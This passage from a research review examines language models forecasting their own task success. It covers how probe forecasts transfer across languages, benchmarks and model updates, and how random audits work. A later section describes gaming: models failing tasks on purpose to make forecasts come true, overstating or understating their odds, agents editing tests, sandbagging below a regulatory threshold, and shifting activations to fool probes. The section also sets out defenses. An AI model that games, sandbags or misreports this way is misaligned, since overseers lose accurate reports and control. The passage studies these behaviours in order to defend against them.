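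The success rate can also change. In one test set, 42% of Qwen's Python programs passed, but only 24% of its C++ programs did. AUROC doesn't reflect such a change because it measures only how well the forecasts rank tasks. A company that wants probabilities of success would therefore have to recalibrate the forecasts even where the ranking is still good.

One method asks the model whether a finished program is correct and uses the probability it gives to "Yes" as the score. Changing the language barely affected the method's AUROC, which fell from 0.759 to 0.755 for Qwen and from 0.696 to 0.691 for GPT-OSS. This method judges existing code rather than forecasting failure before an attempt, but it illustrates the advantage of a signal that doesn't have to be fitted to a particular language.

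### New benchmarks

Campos and colleagues also took probes trained on either LiveCodeBench (programming-contest problems) or BigCodeBench (practical tasks that use software libraries) and tested them on the other. These probes read the model's activations while it judged finished programs. The researchers averaged each probe's scores over several programs for the same problem and used the average to predict whether at least half of those programs would pass.

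| Model and test benchmark | Trained on the same benchmark | Trained on the other one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, LiveCodeBench | 0.906 | 0.884 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, BigCodeBench | 0.671 | 0.638 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, LiveCodeBench | 0.791 | 0.759 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, BigCodeBench | 0.712 | 0.615 |

Three of the four losses are small. Campos and colleagues attribute successful transfer largely to the probes recognizing hard problems. The probes were poor at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same problem. Given a passing and a failing program in a new language, they ranked the passing one higher only 58% to 64% of the time.

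This is a drawback for choosing among finished programs, but it's encouraging for forecasting. Before an attempt, a forecaster can only recognize hard problems, and that ability seems to transfer. However, the study didn't test a probe on the last prompt token across benchmarks, so it offers only indirect evidence that forecasts made before an attempt would transfer.

Transfer also depends on what the probe predicts. A probe predicting whether Qwen's own verdict on a program was right scored 0.699 on LiveCodeBench but 0.480 on BigCodeBench, no better than guessing. A probe trained on BigCodeBench reached 0.639 on that benchmark.

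Results for four open models look more favorable in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Klassert, 2026), a master's thesis by one of the same researchers. Moving between the benchmarks usually lowered AUROC by 0.04 to 0.13. Klassert also held out whole areas of programming from BigCodeBench, such as cryptography or working with dates and times. On average over seven areas, this lowered AUROC by at most about 0.02 for each model.

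These probes read activations while the model was writing the code or after it had finished, so they had more information than a forecast made before the attempt. Klassert also reports the best of six probe designs for each test, which makes the results look better. On BigCodeBench, the probes scored only 0.64 to 0.73 even without a change of area, so their scores had less room to fall.

Scores depended heavily on the test benchmark. Probes trained on the version of BigCodeBench with short instructions scored 0.73 to 0.82 on LiveCodeBench, higher than the same model's probes scored on BigCodeBench itself. LiveCodeBench's contest problems probably vary more, and more visibly, in difficulty, so a high score after transfer can mean that the new tasks are easy to rank rather than that the probe is robust.

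### When the model changes

A probe's weights apply to particular numbers in a particular model's activations. If the developer retrains the model, those numbers may represent something else, and if a new model has activations of a different length, the old probe can't run. None of the studies in this section tested a probe after an update or fine-tuning, so it is unknown how much a model can change before its probe stops working.

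Small changes in settings seem harmless. When Yang and colleagues reduced the sampling temperature to a quarter of the recommended value, average success on TriviaQA changed by at most one percentage point, and the probes' Brier scores rose by about 0.02.

Changes that make a model better or worse matter more, because old outcomes then no longer reflect how well it performs. A larger reasoning budget made GPT-OSS-20B more accurate on MATH, so forecasts fitted to the lower budget would be too pessimistic at the higher one. Asking the model for a forecast doesn't necessarily solve this. Suvarna and colleagues found that extra training raised a small model's success rate but slightly lowered its stated forecasts of success.

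### Why guarantees lapse

The statistical guarantees for systems that ask a human for help hold only if new tasks come from the same source as the calibration tasks. When the source changes, results on the calibration tasks no longer predict results on the new ones.

A 5% failure rate among accepted tasks can be the average of two types of task, one that makes up nine tenths of them and fails 2% of the time, and a harder one that fails 32% of the time. If the harder type grows to half of the accepted tasks, the overall failure rate rises to 17%, even though the model, the probe and the cutoff stay the same.

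A change in the mix like this one is fairly easy to correct. If the company can recognize the two types, it can recalculate the failure rate for the new proportions and choose a stricter cutoff. It can't do this for a type of task missing from its records. If a tenth of the accepted tasks are of an unknown type, the old results show only that the overall failure rate will be at most 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 100%, or 14.5%. Collecting more examples of the old tasks won't lower that limit.

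### Refitting and mixing the training data

The most direct remedy is to refit the probe on the new tasks, which can take little data. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got reasonable performance on trivia with about 160 graded questions, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of more than 48,000. Yang and colleagues found that ten attempts per question worked about as well as 100 for estimating the success rates used in training, which removes most of the work of producing the labels.

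These savings apply to trivia and school mathematics, where a program can grade the answers. For a coding agent, 160 graded examples could require 160 long runs, each with a reliable test. Campos and colleagues leave open whether a few examples in a new programming language would be enough. Recalibration needs fewer examples than refitting because it adjusts only a curve, so it makes sense to check first whether the old probe still ranks the new tasks correctly.

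Another option is to train on a mixture of tasks from the start. In tests by Stacey and colleagues, training on several other datasets worked much better than training on a single dataset from the same task, with the same total number of examples. Variety seems to make a probe less likely to rely on quirks of one dataset.

Training on more varied data didn't always help, though. Yang and colleagues trained probes on TriviaQA and GSM8K together. On the AIME, the mixed probe beat both single-dataset probes for all three models. On MATH, it did worse than the probe trained on GSM8K alone for all three, and for Qwen3-8B its Brier score was twice as high (0.138 against 0.068). On general exam questions, mixed training helped with GPT-OSS-20B but not Qwen3-8B.

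Campos and colleagues looked for the part of the activations that the model itself uses. They swapped small parts of the activations between runs to find six directions that controlled the model's verdict on a program, then trained a probe on those directions alone. This probe beat the best ordinary method by 0.04 at predicting whether Qwen's verdicts were right in a new language. It had no significant advantage for GPT-OSS, or for predicting whether the program itself worked.

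### Detecting unfamiliar tasks

A system can also measure how unusual a new task is and trust the probe less when it is far from the training examples. Stacey and colleagues used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a set of activations is from the average of the training set, allowing for how much the training activations normally vary in each direction. If R is the share of training examples that are closer to the average than the new one, their method gives the model's token probabilities a weight of

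R + 0.5 when R is at most 0.5, and 1 otherwise

The probe gets the remaining weight, so its share is at most one half and drops to zero for any task more unusual than the typical training example.

Combining the probe with token probabilities worked well on short answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, the combination scored 0.66 on familiar data, compared with 0.63 for the probe alone. After a change of task it scored 0.57, the same as the token probabilities alone, because the method had switched the probe off. On long answers, the token probabilities were no better than guessing, so the combination did worse than the probe on familiar data and was close to chance after a change of task.

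A forecaster would need a different fallback, because token probabilities for an answer aren't available before the attempt. It could use the model's stated forecast or overall success rate, but if failure would have serious consequences, passing unfamiliar tasks to a person is safest.

A detector that only measures how far new tasks are from earlier ones can't catch every shift. If a company changes the tools an agent can use during a task, the detector may still classify the tasks as familiar even though the agent's chance of success is quite different. Detecting that change requires outcomes from new attempts.

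### Auditing a random sample

To get those outcomes, the company can check a random sample of the tasks that the model accepted. Suppose it audits 100 accepted tasks a week, expects 5% to have failed, and investigates whenever it finds at least ten failures. It would have a false alarm in about 3% of weeks. If the true failure rate rose to 15%, the company would investigate in about 94% of weeks, but if the rate rose only to 7%, it would investigate in about one week in six. Detecting small changes takes larger samples or several weeks.

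The sample has to be random and should include tasks with very high forecasts. User complaints can't replace the audit, since people may not notice a wrong answer that looks right. The audited results can also provide new examples for recalibrating or refitting the probe.

Auditing accepted tasks can't show when the forecasts have become too pessimistic. After an update, a model might be able to do many of the tasks that the old cutoff sends to people. To find out, the company could have the model attempt a random sample of these tasks while people do them too, and use only the people's work.

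Audits find failures only after they happen, so they suit a steady flow of tasks in which a single mistake is tolerable. If one failure on a new kind of task could do serious harm, a person should check every attempt until there are enough results to set a cutoff.

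## How could the forecasts be gamed?

A model trained to forecast its own success can learn to fail on purpose, because failure is the easiest outcome to predict correctly. Researchers have produced this behavior in the laboratory. There are other ways to distort a forecast, such as overstating the odds of success to win work or wording a request to influence a router's choice, but the evidence for them comes mostly from arguments and mathematical models.

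### Failing on purpose

A model that forecasts its own success also does the task, so unlike a weather forecaster, it can make its forecast come true. Although trying hard doesn't guarantee success, the model can nearly always make a forecast of failure correct by failing on purpose.

Suppose training gives the Brier reward for the forecast plus a bonus of w for success:

reward = wY + 1 − (c − Y)²

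Here c is the forecast, and Y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If the model's chance of success is p, and it tries its best and forecasts p, its expected reward is

wp + 1 − p(1 − p)

A model that fails on purpose and forecasts 0 gets a reward of exactly 1. If it tries instead, with probability p of success, and forecasts p, it gains wp on average from the bonus w for success and loses p(1 − p) on average from forecast error. Trying therefore gives at least as much expected reward only if wp is at least p(1 − p), so p must be at least 1 − w.

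With a bonus of 0.3, a model gets a higher expected reward from trying than from deliberately failing only if its chance of success is above 70%. At 60%, trying and forecasting honestly gives an expected reward of 0.18 + 1 − 0.24 = 0.94, while deliberately failing and forecasting that failure gives 1. With no bonus, deliberate failure gives a higher expected reward on every task the model isn't certain to complete. With a bonus of 1, which Damani and colleagues used, it never does. These results are derived from the reward formula, not from observing models.

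Measures of forecast quality would improve, so they wouldn't expose the problem. Suppose a model's chance of success is 60% on half its tasks and 90% on the other half, and the bonus is 0.3.

| | Tries every task | Fails the harder half on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 75% | 45% |
| Brier score | 0.165 | 0.045 |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Average reward | 1.06 | 1.09 |

A company that looked only at the forecasts would think the training had gone very well.

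A model can learn to give up and forecast 0 without planning to. If it occasionally does this and is rewarded for it, reinforcement learning will make it do so more often.

Tan and colleagues saw this happen when they trained models on the Brier or logarithmic score alone. Accuracy fell to almost zero, and a small Qwen model learned to answer "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. They also found that models can give up on only some questions when the reward for correctness is too small. Li and colleagues, who developed CoCA, got a similar result when they trained a model for accuracy first and for confidence alone afterward. The model learned to refuse or give trivial answers, with forecasts near 0. Because CoCA's forecasts come before the answer, this is the closest evidence for self-forecasts.

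The agents in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, whose training gave equal weight to success and calibration, showed no sign of failing on purpose. Their success rate held steady on household chores and rose from 15% to 26% in text adventures.

CoCA avoids this incentive because it rewards the forecast and the answer separately. But the model reads its own forecast as it writes the answer, so a low forecast might still make the answer worse.

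### Forecasts that change the outcome

The problem predates language models. In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) pointed out that a company may reward sabotage if it lets employees bet on whether a product will be released successfully.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules assumes the forecast has no effect on the event. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023). They call a forecast honest if it matches the forecaster's beliefs after the forecast is released. They proved that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations where an honest forecast exists but a different one scores better. Under fairly mild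 conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest unless it is at the very edge of the scale.

A self-forecast could influence the outcome even if the model always tries its best. Suppose a company gives more computing time to tasks with higher forecasts, so that every extra 10 points of forecast adds 2 points to the chance of success. Suppose also that, for one task, a forecast of 70% leads to exactly a 70% chance of success. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) gives a formula for the forecast with the highest expected Brier reward. Here that forecast is about 77%, although the chance of success is then only 71%. Overstating raises the expected reward because it moves the chance of success closer to 100%, where expected errors are smaller.

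The gain in this example is only about 0.003 per task, so a model might never learn to exploit it in training. The distortion can be larger when the forecast has more influence. In simple simulations with the Brier score, Oesterheld and colleagues often found errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points. They also proved that for yes-or-no outcomes, a suitable scoring rule can make the error as small as we like if the forecast's influence is limited. But such a rule has to reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained on it might forecast badly where the reward is small. None of these theorems and simulations involves a language model.

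### Overstating and understating the odds

A forecaster may also care about the decision based on the forecast. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor choosing between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony. A weather forecaster related to the hall's owner has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain.

The Brier reward does little to discourage slightly overstated forecasts, because small errors barely reduce it. Suppose a company lets a model attempt only tasks with a forecast of at least 92%, and the true chance of success on one task is 85%. Raising the forecast to 92% lowers the model's expected reward by 0.07², or about 0.005. If its training also gives it more than 0.005 for being assigned the task, overstating the forecast increases its total expected reward. A vendor that earns money on every task its model attempts has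 a similar incentive to favor high forecasts.

Boutilier proposes a payment that cancels the forecaster's interest in the decision, leaving only the reward for accuracy. To set it exactly, the buyer has to know how much the forecaster gains from each possible decision. If the buyer knows this only roughly, some incentive to misreport remains, although Boutilier derives limits on the resulting distortion.

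Understating the chance of success is harder to catch than overstating it, because a low forecast can keep the model from attempting the task. If a model forecasts a 40% chance of success and the company gives the task to a person instead, nobody learns that the model would have succeeded. Training could encourage understating by penalizing failures more than refusals.

The concern that language models might strategically misreport their odds of success is so far theoretical. Current models give high odds, but that isn't good evidence of strategic misreporting, since ordinary overconfidence would also produce high odds. In the contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues, the models' choices closely followed their stated odds, which suggests that they weren't stating one estimate and acting on another.

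### Benchmarks that reward guessing

Developers have incentives too, and published benchmarks shape them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. A model that always guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know".

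Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found only one that gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. The effect of this scoring on models is harder to establish. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. We would expect this from a model trained to guess, but it doesn't prove that benchmarks caused the behavior. In experiments by Damani and colleagues, rewarding only right answers left one model's stated confidence uninformative, which offers some support for a causal link.

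The link to self-forecasts is indirect, because these benchmarks don't require models to state their odds of success. They make a model that attempts everything look better than one that declines tasks it would probably fail, so training a model for accurate forecasts and sensible refusals may lower its ranking.

Kalai and colleagues want to change how existing benchmarks are scored. In the version that Tan and colleagues describe, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right gains an average of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points by answering, while one with a 60% chance loses an average of 0.6.

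This scoring also helps explain why a large enough bonus prevents deliberate failure. Tan and colleagues prove that if the threshold t varies and the model answers whenever its stated odds are above it, failing on purpose never improves the average score. This is because declining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns less. If each threshold is weighted in proportion to 1 − t, the average is exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues used.

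### Swaying a router or spoiling a probe

A router's forecast can depend on how a request looks as well as how hard it is. Prompt length and word frequencies both help predict whether a model will succeed, and users control both. If users pay the same for every request, those who want the strongest model have a reason to make easy requests look hard. The company then pays for a more expensive attempt than the request needed. If a hard request looks routine, the router can also send it to a model that is too weak.

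The argument for this risk is based on how routers work, not on a case or a direct test. The nearest laboratory evidence is an experiment by Saxena and Upadhyay, in which adding a sentence of doubt changed models' decisions. But they added it to the models' reasoning, where an ordinary user can't write.

A probe's forecasts are informative only because activations in one direction were correlated with success when the researcher fitted it. If a developer then trains the model to produce high forecasts from the probe, the model could learn to do the tasks better, but it could also just shift its activations in that direction, which would raise the forecasts while the model kept failing as often as before.

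The same thing could happen more slowly if the developer never uses the probe as a reward but keeps choosing the model version with the highest forecasts. Training a model so that its activations match real outcomes, as Alkiek and colleagues did, is safer because a high forecast on a failed task then counts as an error. The danger to probes is also still theoretical, though it follows quite directly from how a probe works.

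### Accurate forecasts in the wrong hands

Even an accurate self-forecast can be harmful. Barkan and colleagues argue that it helps a misused or misaligned agent choose when to act. Their example is an agent carrying out a cyberattack, where a failed step can lead to detection. An agent that can predict which steps it would fail is more dangerous than an equally skilled one that can't.

*Do LLMs know what they're capable of?*, a companion post by the same researchers, estimated the size of this effect from models' forecasts on programming tasks. It modeled an agent that chooses which contracts to accept. The agent earns 1 for success and loses 1 for failure, as in the researchers' experiment, and half the contracts are within its ability. If it acted on GPT-4.1's stated odds of success, it would accept every contract and break even. If the odds were first corrected for overconfidence, it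 would earn about 0.1 per contract, compared with 0.5 for a perfect forecaster. When nearly all or nearly none of the contracts were within a model's ability, even corrected odds were no better than chance.

The researchers also modeled an AI that deliberately scores below its true ability on a test, perhaps to avoid a regulatory threshold. If it is overconfident, it will score lower than it intended. For example, a model that expects to get 80% right but wants to score 40% would deliberately fail half the questions. If its true ability is 50%, it would score 25%. In the researchers' calculation, Claude Opus 4 aiming for GPT-4.1's score would have scored below Llama Scout, the weakest model they tested, which would look suspicious. Newer Claude models came closer to their targets. A model that can answer every question would not make this error, so such tests should include some questions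 that are too hard for it.

In a third scenario, about evading oversight, current forecasts also appeared to be better than choosing at random. All three scenarios are calculations based on stated odds, and no model attempted the behavior they describe.

Forecasts of failure are also useful for oversight, since a company can withhold a task when failure is likely. The company can get much of this benefit without improving the odds that the model itself gives, by recalibrating them in separate software, using a probe whose output the model never sees, or relying on an outside predictor. If the company instead trains the model to state accurate odds, an agent acting on its own would also have better odds to guide its decisions.

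This distinction does not protect against a person who wants to misuse the model and has records of its results, because that person can do the same recalibration. For ordinary work, the benefits still seem to outweigh the harm, because a company can use the forecasts on every task, while the harm requires a malicious user or a misaligned model in a situation where failure has serious consequences. But nobody has measured the benefits and harm on a common scale, and the balance would be worse for an agent with access to dangerous tools.

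### Defenses

The most basic defense is to check outcomes in a way the model can't control. A coding agent that can edit the tests can make a forecast of 100% come true without fixing the bug. The tests should run somewhere the agent can't change them, and they should cover what the user needs.

A developer can remove the incentive for deliberate failure by having a separate model make the forecasts, since a model that doesn't do the tasks can't fail them on purpose. This may not make the forecasts much less accurate, because a separate Qwen model predicted Kimi K2.6's success at least as well as Kimi did. If one model has to both forecast and do the tasks, the bonus for success should be at least as large as the Brier penalty, and the developer should track the success rate as well as forecast quality.

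Random audits make misreporting riskier, as long as they include tasks with low forecasts, since those forecasts would otherwise never be tested. Chan's analysis adds a penalty that grows with the gap between the forecast and the true chance. In the example where the best-scoring forecast was 77% instead of 70%, subtracting the square of that gap from the reward would lower the best-scoring forecast to 72.5%. Chan notes that it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm. A developer could subtract it during training, but only with a good independent estimate of the true chance.

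A model can appear honest in an audit by understating its odds and then failing the audited task on purpose. Comparing its results with an outside predictor's forecasts can help detect this. Suppose a predictor fitted to the model's earlier results expects 60% success on a group of tasks, and the model begins to fail a third of those it could complete. Its success rate falls to 40%, and over 50 tasks that gap is nearly three standard errors. But if the model was already failing tasks on purpose when the company collected the earlier results, the predictor will have learned to expect those failures, and results from other models would be a better guide.

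Turning this comparison into a contest would be a mistake, because the model could gain by failing on purpose. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* shows that zero-sum competition between forecasters removes their incentive to influence a decision, but that result doesn't carry over when one forecaster also does the task. If the model's reward were the outside predictor's squared error minus its own, and the outside predictor honestly forecast a 60% chance of success, the model would earn 0 by matching that forecast and 0.36 by forecasting 0% and deliberately failing.

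The simplest way to protect probes is to leave their forecasts out of the reward and out of decisions about which version of the model to keep. After each round of training, the developer can compare the old probe with a new one fitted to fresh outcomes. If only the new probe ranks tasks well, the model still contains the information but represents it differently. If neither does, a linear probe can no longer recover the information, and the developer needs another forecaster.
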